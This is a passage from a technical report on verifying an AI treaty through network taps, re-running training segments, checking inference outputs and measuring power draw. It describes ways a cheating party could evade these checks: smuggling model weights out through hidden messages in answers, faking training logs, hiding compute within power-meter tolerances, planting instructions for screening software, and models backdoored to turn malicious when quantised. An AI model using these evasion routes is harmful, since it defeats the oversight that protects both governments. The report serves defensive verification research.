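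These taps also put more strain on the network. A splitter adds no delay, but it diverts 5 or 10% of the light, and some links have little light to spare. Cankaya expects that even a 10% loss would measurably increase failures across a large site, and a brief failure on one link can interrupt a whole training run. Supply is another obstacle. At one optical switch for every 256 chips, the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would need about 79,000 switches, but manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

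Optical splitters can't copy all traffic, because chips inside a rack often communicate over copper wires. A tap on those wires would have to read the electrical signal and send it on, which adds delay and requires the manufacturer's help. Racks are also growing, and Cankaya thinks a single one of Nvidia's planned NVL576 racks could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. Similarly, if taps cover only the links between Google's groups of more than 9,000 chips, they miss the traffic within each group.

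Cankaya would install boundary taps first, then storage taps over several months, and taps between chips over several years. This order seems right given the costs, but it means the verifier would see little of the traffic between chips for the first few years of a treaty.

### Encrypted traffic

Ordinary encryption is manageable. If a site encrypts its internal traffic, the tap hashes the encrypted data and the prover keeps the key. Once the connection has ended and the key is no longer in use, the prover can hand over the encrypted data and the key for testing.

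Trusted execution environments are a much harder problem because they hide the keys even from the machine's owner, so the prover can't decrypt its own records. Nvidia is extending this protection to more of the links between its chips, but some other AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's, don't encrypt theirs. The two main approaches to verification therefore conflict, because trusted execution environments make a chip's own reports more credible but a tap's records less useful. The Berkeley workshop identified a related conflict with the encrypted-traffic requirements of Security Level 5, a proposed standard for protecting AI data centres from the most capable states. A treaty might have to ban this kind of encryption on tapped links and rely on the taps to detect the theft of customers' data.

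### Guarded buildings and secret computation

Taps are useful only if data can't get around them. Cankaya assumes constant monitoring of who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, sensors for suspicious radio signals and sound, and occasional inspections of the equipment. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that this is affordable if the verifier tolerates some leakage. Smuggling out a model with 70 billion weights at 5 kilobits a second would take over three years. If the verifier accepts leakage at that rate, the parts for shielding, jamming and sensors might cost less than 1% as much as the chips. That estimate comes from three weeks of research by Cankaya and leaves out guards and inspectors, whom a government might be less willing to accept than the equipment. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement against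 a skilled attacker.

Even perfect taps record traffic only where they are installed, so searching for hidden data centres remains just as important.

Boundary taps at a monitored site mainly stop results from leaving, and they don't stop the chips from computing. A prover could hide instructions in ordinary-looking customer requests, which Cankaya and colleagues leave unrestricted, and run a forbidden job on spare chips. The taps are a serious barrier to removing a large model for use elsewhere, provided that the verifier can stop data from leaking out in the model's answers. They are much weaker when the valuable result is short. A report of 10,000 tokens, long enough to explain a better training method or a weapon design, takes about 170,000 bits. At the 5 kilobits a second that MIRI would tolerate, it would leave the site in 34 seconds.

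## Re-running parts of a training run

A network tap gives the verifier hashes, which stop the prover from changing its records but don't show whether the records are true. For a training run, the most direct test is to repeat part of the computation and see whether it produces the weights the prover recorded.

Re-running part of a training run can work because training is a long series of small steps that each adjust the weights using a batch of data. Anyone who starts from the same weights with the same data, code and settings should get the same new weights. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the data, but a starting number called a random seed determines these, and the prover can record it.

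Researchers call the whole record a training transcript. A check would go roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the prover sends the verifier hashes of the code, settings, random seed and training data.
2. During training, the prover regularly saves a checkpoint and sends its hash. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights, plus some running averages that the training program keeps for each one.
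3. After the run, the verifier picks random segments, each of which runs from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The prover brings the checkpoints and data for those segments to an isolated computer facility, which compares them with the hashes. Both governments have to trust this facility, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".
5. The facility loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

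Suppose a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP took 1,000 H100s 289 days, and the prover saved checkpoints at 1,000 points. Each segment then took all the chips about seven hours. The sampling formula from the first section gives the chance of finding a false segment.

| Segments re-run | Share of the original computing | Time on 1,000 H100s | Chance of detection if 5% of segments are false | Chance if one segment is false |
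|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3 days | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 14 days | 92% | 5% |

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computing needed for the checks. If the prover saved the same run at 10,000 points and 5% of the segments were still false, 50 checks would again have a 92% chance of finding a false one, but would take only 0.5% of the original computing. A checkpoint for a model with 100 billion weights takes about 1.2 terabytes at four bytes per number. Hard drives to store 10,000 of them would cost roughly €200,000 at the price assumed in the previous section, less than 1% of the cost of the chips.

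Storing the training data can be a bigger problem, since it may include medical records or classified intelligence. For such data, Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier choose a random sample using only the hashes, so the prover has to keep only the data in that sample.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of using training transcripts to verify a treaty comes from Shavit's 2023 design. Software built into each AI chip would save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory about once every ten days and keep its hash. The timing would be random, because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before a snapshot. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and check for tampering. For each hash, the prover would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. A chip used in a secret run would hold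 a hash that the prover couldn't honestly explain.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, they would need to examine about 770 chips a year if the run used $10^{25}$ FLOP, and 60 if it used slightly more than $10^{26}$. To catch the smaller run anywhere among ten million faster chips worldwide, they would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit estimates that this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

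The scheme depends on trustworthy software in every chip. It is also hard to apply to chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, because Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to recognise AI training. Some chips would therefore be exempt at first.

Shavit adapted the transcript test from a method for settling who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers log their checkpoints and the order of their data. If someone stole the model, only the real developer could show how it was trained. A judge would check the log by re-running the segments of training in which the weights had changed most. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take a thief at least as much computing as training the model.

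Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) proved this wrong in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, producing fake logs that passed the test with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. A treaty verifier also faces a more dangerous opponent than a thief who wants to save computing. A government that has secretly trained a forbidden model already has the true transcript, and might spend more than the original run cost to turn it into a convincing false one.

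In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed two defences. One requires the prover to calculate its random seed from a hash of the entire dataset. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in the dataset changes the order completely. This makes it very hard to train a model first and then invent an innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights.

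Their other defence uses the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. For a training example $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, they define memorisation as

$$M(d,W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d,W),$$

where $L(d,W)$ is the model's error on the example and $\bar{L}(W)$ is its average error on data kept out of training. In honest runs, average memorisation of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. Invented checkpoints lacked this pattern. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data, and Choi and colleagues put the cost of both defences at 1.3% of the original training.

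They tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The memorisation test detected invented checkpoints and declared data that the prover had skipped, but it missed undeclared extra data, because a verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. Re-running a segment revealed the extra data, even when it was only 5% of the segment and came from a different source. But the verifier has to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection.

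Recent work supports the view that low-compute statistical tests can't replace re-running. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained small networks and tried to catch invented runs in two ways, by looking for anomalies in statistics recorded at every training step and by re-running random segments. If the forger copied the statistics from genuine training, none of the anomaly detectors tested could separate invented runs from honest ones. Re-running caught invented runs about as often as the sampling formula predicts, provided that the choice of segments stayed secret until the prover had committed to the run. The largest network had 500,000 weights, far fewer than a modern language model.

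### Why two chips disagree

Honest re-runs often give slightly different weights. Computers store decimal numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, suppose a chip that keeps three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

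An AI chip splits such sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. Dividing the same training run among four chips instead of two can also change the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny at first but grow as training continues.

A verifier who can't expect an exact match has to set a tolerance. Choi and colleagues compare the size of the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved during the segment. If $W_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $W_1$ the recorded end and $\hat{W}_1$ the end of the re-run, the relative error is

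$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_1 - W_1\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_1 - W_0\| + \|W_1 - W_0\|\right)}.$$

If the weights moved a distance of 100 in both runs and ended 1 apart, the error is 1%. A strict tolerance leads to false accusations, while a loose one gives a cheater room to hide changes. Exact reproduction would remove this trade-off for the segments the verifier re-runs.

The simplest way to make a re-run match the original exactly is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps. A chip running RepOps can still calculate different entries of a result at the same time, but it adds up the terms within each entry one by one. This leaves some of the chip's processors idle, which slows the computation.

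Exact reproduction also allows Verde to settle disputes with little computation. If the prover and the verifier run the same training but get different weights, they compare the hashes of their checkpoints to find where they first disagree. They then repeat that stretch with more frequent checkpoints until they have narrowed the dispute to one step. With 20 checkpoints in each round, they repeat less than 6% of the training. Next, they compare hashes of the calculations within that step to find the single operation in dispute, such as one matrix multiplication. A referee recomputes only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, and can identify who got it wrong. This could suit a treaty well, because a neutral referee would need neither a large data centre nor the whole model. However, the referee never steps in if both sides report the same false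 result.

RepOps worked only for training on a single chip with 32-bit numbers. Two projects from 2026 go further. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s so that anyone can repeat any step exactly on a single ordinary computer. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every hundred steps.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to fix the order of addition. It uses 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a chip can often add up a long list of them without rounding, in which case the order makes no difference. The software detects many of these cases and does the remaining sums with a slower, exact method. In a test of 200 training steps on a model with 8 billion weights, AMD and Nvidia chips produced identical results.

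| Method | What can vary without changing the result | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software, as reported by Rhyner and colleagues | Nothing; the same setup gives the same result each time | 2% more time |
| RepOps, as tested by Arun and colleagues | The chip, if one chip does all the work | 67% more time on an A100 and 374% on an older T4, for a model with 1 billion weights |
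| OPEN-1B | The type and number of chips | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
| CertiSum | AMD or Nvidia chips; how the work is divided | 12 to 61% more time for larger inputs |

The cheapest option for a treaty is to equip the isolated facility with the same chips and software that the prover used. *DASH* (2026) describes repeatable training as increasingly standard practice in the industry, although it can reduce speed by up to 38%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model repeatable.

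But if the verifier uses the prover's type of chip, the chip's maker may have hidden something in it. If different chips give identical results, each government can repeat the segment on its own hardware inside the facility. CertiSum is the most promising way to get identical results, though Rhyner and colleagues haven't tested it on Huawei's chips, and it works only for training in one 4-bit format. It also slows the prover's entire run, not just the segments that the verifier repeats. Even a 12% slowdown is more than the 10% overhead that Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept.

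### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match shows that the declared data and code turn one checkpoint into the next. Like any check on declared records, it can't reveal a second run the prover never declared. To rule that out, the verifier needs other evidence, such as Shavit's snapshots or measurements of how heavily the chips were used.

Re-running also can't establish that the data was harmless. If a prover trains a model on instructions for making weapons and declares every document, each segment will still match. Donaghy and colleagues similarly note that their method lets an auditor be certain what went into the model but doesn't remove bias. Finding dangerous material requires separate software that reads the data. This software can search the whole dataset, because reading text takes far less computing than training on it, but both governments have to agree on what it should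 look for.

Starting weights are harder to check. If a developer claims to have started from scratch, the verifier can recreate the random weights from the seed. But developers often build on an existing model, which Jia and colleagues would allow if that model has its own valid proof. The verifier can then follow a chain of transcripts back to random weights. The chain breaks if the developer began with a model from before the treaty, or downloaded one whose maker kept no transcript. Re-running also can't show whether the developer stole the starting weights or bought them, because the results match either way.

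The two governments could partly solve this by exchanging hashes of all their existing large models when the treaty begins. A prover could then use any model on the list as a starting point, but couldn't later pass off a secretly trained model as an old one. The hashes wouldn't reveal how the listed models had been made. A government could also keep a model secret by leaving it off the list, but then it couldn't declare a run that started from that model.

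### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In ordinary training, the prover can commit to all the data in advance, but not in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks. The seed that Choi and colleagues calculate from the dataset therefore doesn't work for reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it.

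The prover can still commit to each attempt as it happens. The record has to include the task, the version of the model that attempted it, the output and the score. The verifier then checks that this version produced the output, that the score is right and that the next change to the weights follows from it.

Checking outputs can take much less computation than producing them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on outputs from computers that the organisers did not trust. Checking those outputs was up to 100 times faster than generating them. The system in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) stores a four-byte summary of the model's internal state for each token, to show which version of the model produced it. If 10,000 chips each generate 2,000 tokens a second for 30 days, they produce about 52 trillion tokens,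 and the summaries take up about 200 terabytes, which is large but affordable to store.

It is harder to repeat what happens outside the model, which may run programs, play games or search the web during reinforcement learning. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a log that links every action and weight update in a chain of hashes, so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Replaying the actions confirmed that the log was accurate in two test environments that always respond the same way to the same actions. The paper warns that this doesn't certify the original training process or prove that the logging software recorded the run faithfully at the time. Websites are less predictable. If a page the model read in March has changed by June, the verifier can only replay the prover's copy. A tap that hashed the page when it arrived would at least show that the prover hadn't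 made up the copy later.

Rhyner and colleagues point out that developers often use one program to generate the attempts and another to train on them, and that the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same output. An honest record may therefore contain small inconsistencies that look like tampering, unless both programs use exactly reproducible arithmetic.

Tests of the finished model can't fill the gaps in these records. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that training on tasks a model could already do well often changes its weights only slightly. An auditor with only the final weights may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer used those tasks.

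Distillation leaves a more regular record, because the developer can collect the large model's outputs first and then commit to them as an ordinary dataset. The verifier can re-run the small model's training exactly and still not know where the text came from. If a treaty counts the large model's computing towards the small model's total, the prover also has to identify the large model and provide records of how it generated the text. This is feasible if both models ran at monitored sites. If the developer bought the text from a foreign company over the internet, the prover doesn't have the large model's weights to supply for a re-run.

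## Checking which model produced an output

Under an approved-models rule, the verifier has to link each answer to a model on the list, whether the answer comes from a company's internal work or a public chatbot. The text alone rarely shows which model wrote it. In an example from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, governments might want to check that the model doing a company's internal research is a specific one that has passed agreed tests. Baker and colleagues consider a simple split between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, partly because generating training data counts as inference.

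### Re-running a recorded answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Each time, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software then adds a random number to each score, so that answers vary, and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called temperature controls how much the random numbers affect the choice. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who has the seed can recreate them.

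This makes an answer checkable in much the same way as a training step. The prover commits to a record of each answer and later brings a random sample of the records to the isolated facility, along with the model's weights. Each record must contain the prompt, the output, the model version, the settings and the seed, plus any instructions the company adds to the prompt and any reasoning it hides from the customer. A trusted copy of the model processes the prompt and the recorded answer together to calculate the scores at every position. The facility's software then adds the random numbers from the seed to the scores and compares the highest-scoring token at each position with the recorded one.

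A model can read an existing answer faster than it can generate one, because the chips can process all the tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

If the prover could choose the seed, it could try many until one produced the text it wanted. *Sable* (2026), a design for proving that a server ran a model correctly, therefore requires a seed that the server didn't pick. Under a treaty, the two governments could generate seeds with the digital coin toss described earlier.

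### Why honest answers don't always match

Chips round their calculations in slightly different ways, as in training. This usually makes no difference to the chosen token, but it can when two candidates are nearly tied. Suppose the prover's chip and the verifier's chip calculate these scores for the next word:

| Word | Random number | Prover's score | Prover's total | Verifier's score | Verifier's total |
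|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 0.310 | 5.200 | **5.510** | 5.200 | 5.510 |
| fast | 0.605 | 4.900 | 5.505 | 4.908 | **5.513** |

A rounding difference of 0.008 changes the winner from "quick" to "fast". A difference that small couldn't make a word with a total of 2.000 win, because that would take an error of more than 3.5.

The verifier's copy reads the recorded answer instead of writing its own, because if it carried on writing from "fast", the rest of its answer could be completely different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Thinking Machines, which sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. One cause is the number of requests that a chip processes together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of chips also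 affect the output, and that models which reason at length are especially sensitive to these differences.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest answers fail to match a re-run exactly. Across four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed from the re-run, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. A verifier who insisted on exact matches would therefore frequently accuse an honest prover.

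### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), measures how large the mismatches are. Its token version compares the recorded token $t$ with the token $\hat{t}$ that the verifier's copy would have chosen:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Here $\ell$ is the verifier's score for a token, $g$ is the random number and $T$ is the temperature. If the tokens match, $\delta$ is zero. In the example above it is 0.003, which looks like rounding error. The verifier caps extreme values, averages $\delta$ over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

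The activation version compares activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers that a model passes from layer to layer as it writes. The prover compresses some of its model's activations into a short fingerprint and stores it. The verifier calculates a fingerprint from its own copy of the model and compares the two. The comparison gives some evidence even when the tokens match, so the verifier needs far fewer tokens.

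Karvonen and colleagues tested both versions on three fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, running on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts, first honestly and then with deliberate changes. They stored the weights with 4 bits per number instead of the declared 16, which saves memory but slightly alters the model. They also used fewer bits for the numbers in the cache, where the model keeps its calculations about earlier text. Other changes were using the wrong seed and raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

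The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The figures measure how well the test separates honest from altered runs with false alarms limited to 1% of cases. A figure of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change | Token version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 with 100 tokens | 0.51 with 16 tokens |
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 with 300 tokens, 1.000 with 1,000 | 0.985 with 2 tokens, 1.000 with 4 |
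| 8-bit cache | 0.930 with 3,000 tokens, 1.000 with 10,000 | 0.929 with 8 tokens, 0.998 with 16 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.50 with 10,000 tokens | 0.51 with 16 tokens |

The small change in temperature went undetected because Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different chips, which widened the range of normal results. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover, the token version detected it within a few thousand tokens. This is another reason to equip the isolated facility with the prover's type of chip.

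These results are encouraging for an approved-model rule. A 4-bit copy is still nearly the same model, so a wholly different one should be detectable from fewer tokens, although the experiments didn't test this. The number of tokens matters because a random check may cover only one answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites usage data in which the average answer had 600 tokens. At that length, one answer is usually enough to detect 4-bit weights, but detecting the altered cache takes about 17 answers. A prover who made such a small change to only a few answers could hide them among honest ones.

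The activation version has a different gap because it shows that the approved model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A prover could have a forbidden model write an answer, then run the approved model over the text to get a valid fingerprint. For the same reason, the activation version barely detects a wrong seed. A treaty should use the activation version alongside the token version, which checks how each token was chosen.

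#### False alarms in practice

DiFR measures distance from the verifier's chosen reference, so it also flags innocent differences. Karvonen and colleagues used it to test five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Groq's answers were close to the original model's, as advertised. Three companies' answers were further away, but two of these companies, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the gap. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tried to use DiFR to find models that an attacker had designed to turn malicious when stored in 4 bits, but DiFR wrongly flagged honest 4-bit models as well.

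An approved list therefore needs an entry for every version a company runs, including low-precision copies. The two governments also have to agree on which software counts as normal. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, one legitimate package produced differences as large as those from altering the cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. In a treaty, a prover would have an incentive to insist on including such a package, because that would loosen the test.

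### What the tolerance leaves room for

Any tolerance leaves room for the hidden messages described earlier, which could carry a stolen or secretly trained model out through ordinary answers, past the network taps. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, re-running answers with a fixed seed cuts this room to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

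A stricter test causes more false alarms. Even a check that wrongly flags an honest prover only 1% of the time will do so about 32 times in 3,200 checks. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running total of the evidence, which starts at 1 and sets off an alarm if it reaches 200. The total rises after each answer that contains a suspicious mismatch, and otherwise stays the same or falls. Mismatches between candidates that weren't close to a tie count as stronger evidence, because rounding rarely causes them. This guarantees that an honest prover has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

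In tests, the alarm caught a simple form of hidden message after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, with no false alarms. It did much worse against an attacker who knew the seed. On two models it caught all such attacks at the higher leakage rates, but on the other two it caught almost none within 250 answers. Those two were "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token and had more honest mismatches. This is a concern because most frontier models have this design, according to Cankaya. The guarantee also holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to calibrate the test, so every software update could require recalibration.

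Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think the remaining rates could slow the theft of a whole model enough, but wouldn't protect short secrets.

### Reproducing the rounding exactly

If the verifier could reproduce every rounding step, it wouldn't need a tolerance for numerical differences. Thinking Machines developed software that gives a request the same result regardless of how many other requests the chip processes alongside it. Cankaya estimates that this reduces the chips' output by about 20%, twice the overhead that Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from similar software in its V4 model.

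Cankaya's own approach leaves the prover's software alone. The rounding looks random, but in most current software it depends entirely on a few facts that the prover can record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the model is divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together (the batch size)

Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one extra number per step. When Cankaya fixed these conditions, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, except for some models whose software added parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. For one part of a small Qwen model, it predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers that Cankaya compared. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the matrix multiplications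 of three generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor without error.

This would suit a treaty well, because the verifier could check answers without owning or trusting the prover's type of chip. It is slow, but checking only a sample of answers makes it practical. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three large server processors, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating the chip.

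The method isn't ready for every data centre. Cankaya's program covers only Nvidia chips and doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, though Cankaya expects both extensions to be possible. Repeated runs also don't always match. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 runs of the same model on the same input differed, and the software cause is still unknown. A treaty could start with DiFR, which tolerates such problems, and require exact matches from each type of data centre once exact matching works there. Amodo is building a pilot that combines DiFR with network taps on a rack of H200 chips.

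#### Checking without the weights

Both approaches need a copy of the model. Several projects would instead have the prover supply a mathematical proof that it ran the declared model. *Seal, Then Sample* produces a proof that an ordinary processor can check in 46 seconds without the weights, but generating the answer and the proof took about 13.9 hours. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports adding less than 1% to the prover's time in tests on the older LLaMA2 model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation by requiring proofs for only a sample of requests. It also has the server prove how far its answers are from the claimed model's, so rounding differences don't cause a failure.

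A verifier can also test a public chatbot without the prover's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a method that statistically compares a service's answers with those from a reference copy of the model. With ten samples per prompt, the method detected altered models with a median success rate of 77%. But it needs the reference weights and can't test models that a company or an army uses internally, which are the ones a rival would worry about most.

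### Does the site do only inference?

Re-running the prompts behind a site's declared answers on the approved model gives good evidence of whether that model produced them. If a company secretly trained the approved model further and served the new version, its answers should no longer match the approved model's.

Passing the test gives much weaker evidence that the site does nothing else. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and each produces 2,000 tokens a second, all of which pass the test. If each chip could produce 2,500 tokens a second, a fifth of the site's capacity is unexplained, equivalent to 2,000 chips, which is enough for a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about two weeks. The verifier needs another way to measure how busy the chips were, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw alone limits hidden computing only weakly.

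Exact replay can sometimes also reveal unreported requests. Batch size affects rounding, so a prover who adds an unreported request to a batch may change the results for the reported ones, although neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results. Software like DeepSeek's, which makes results independent of the batch, removes this clue. The two governments would have to choose between easier replay and a better chance of noticing hidden requests.

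The test also cannot show whether a site's answers were used to train models elsewhere. The verifier could check by comparing the answers with the training data declared at other monitored sites.

### Approved models, forbidden uses

If someone uses an approved model to plan a cyberattack, every token will match. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect, because the verifier has to judge what the conversation was for. An AI system inside the isolated facility could make that judgment from the recorded prompts and outputs and release only a verdict. Cankaya cites the Agentic Witnessing protocol, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

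Screening works better when there is more forbidden activity to detect. Suppose a company secretly devotes 5% of its conversations to banned AI research, and the screening software flags half of these but also 1% of innocent conversations. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, an honest company would have about 10 flagged and the cheating one about 35. The difference between these totals is clear, even though no single flag is proof of a violation.

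Rare misuse is far harder to find. To catch the ten dangerous conversations in a billion from the earlier example, the software has to check all billion, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about a million flags. Somebody would have to review the flagged conversations, and the prover won't want foreign inspectors reading what its customers wrote. Anthropic already uses a system called Clio to analyse how people use its models, and it shows staff only general summaries. Clio can find coordinated misuse, but Anthropic doesn't let it trigger automatic penalties.

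A dishonest user can also try to deceive the screening software, for example by including instructions to it in the conversation. Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks as an open problem. Rechecking old records with better software would help with this problem too.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing conversations costs only about 0.01% as much as inference, but keeping them for that long conflicts with customers' privacy. To protect customers, they suggest deleting the data after perhaps a few days, letting large customers keep their own logs, or exempting customers who use little. These measures are reasonable when the aim is to catch large violations, since a company would need a great many small customers as accomplices to hide one. But early deletion prevents later screening, and an exemption for small customers would cover a user who needs only ten conversations.

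## Measuring power and memory to rule out hidden work

Re-running a company's training steps and answers can't reveal a job that it never declared. Compute accounting addresses this gap. The verifier estimates how much computing a site's chips could have done in, say, a month, subtracts the declared work, and investigates whatever is left:

$$\text{unexplained computing} = \text{possible computing} - \text{declared computing}.$$

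As with self-reported compute shares, the verifier has to measure the possible total independently.

Even a small error in the total can hide a large run. Suppose inspectors watch a million H100-equivalents and the prover diverts 1% of them, or 10,000 chips. At $4\times10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second per chip, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes them

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{4}\times4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

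| Share of a million chips diverted | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{25}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 1% | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 0.1% | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |

Output at honest sites varies by more than 1%. If a training run reaches 40% of its chips' rated peak one week and 38% the next, its output has fallen by 5%. To notice a small diversion, the verifier would have to know how efficiently each declared job should run on that particular cluster. Baker and colleagues list predicting this efficiency and the job's power draw as unsolved research problems.

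### What a power meter can rule out

Analogue sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as power draw, heat, sound or radio emissions. Like network taps, they don't rely on the prover's chips, and engineers could fit them to existing data centres. Power looks best for accounting because every operation uses energy.

However, some operations use far more energy than others. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. An operation on 32-bit numbers could use 25 times as much energy as one on 8-bit numbers that were all zero. Even among 16-bit operations, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because some numbers make more of the chip's transistors switch than others.

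A prover could exploit this range. It might declare a 16-bit job that could honestly cost 2.19 picojoules per operation, but run it on numbers that cost only 1.10. Each declared operation then saves 1.09 picojoules, which pays for two hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 each, and the meter shows a normal total. In general, if the prover declares $C_d$ operations, the number of hidden operations $C_h$ that fit within a normal energy bill is

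$$C_h \le \frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,C_d+\Delta E}{r_h}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, and $r_h$ is the energy use of a hidden one. $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty in how much energy the chip uses for anything other than computing. This uncertainty is considerable, since the idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts depending on what it had just been doing.

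Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. Applying both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's rated 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the A100 runs 8-bit operations up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This is a theoretical maximum, and it may be that no real program can reach it. But they also built a working example that hid work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

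These readings came from the chip's own energy counter. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and losses in the power supply, which would leave more room for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the calculation for a whole data centre, where the prover could also choose how to spread the declared work among the chips.

### Recognising training by its current

A sensor records both a chip's total power use and how that use rises and falls. Because the pattern depends on what the chip is doing, a verifier may be able to recognise training without knowing how much took place.

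Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a classifier on five-second recordings of the current supplied to an H200. It distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on families of models it hadn't seen. Most disguises made little difference, but training only a small set of added weights and mixing that training with other work reduced detection to between 48% and 88%. A second test, for the moment when the program updates the weights, brought detection back to at least 98%.

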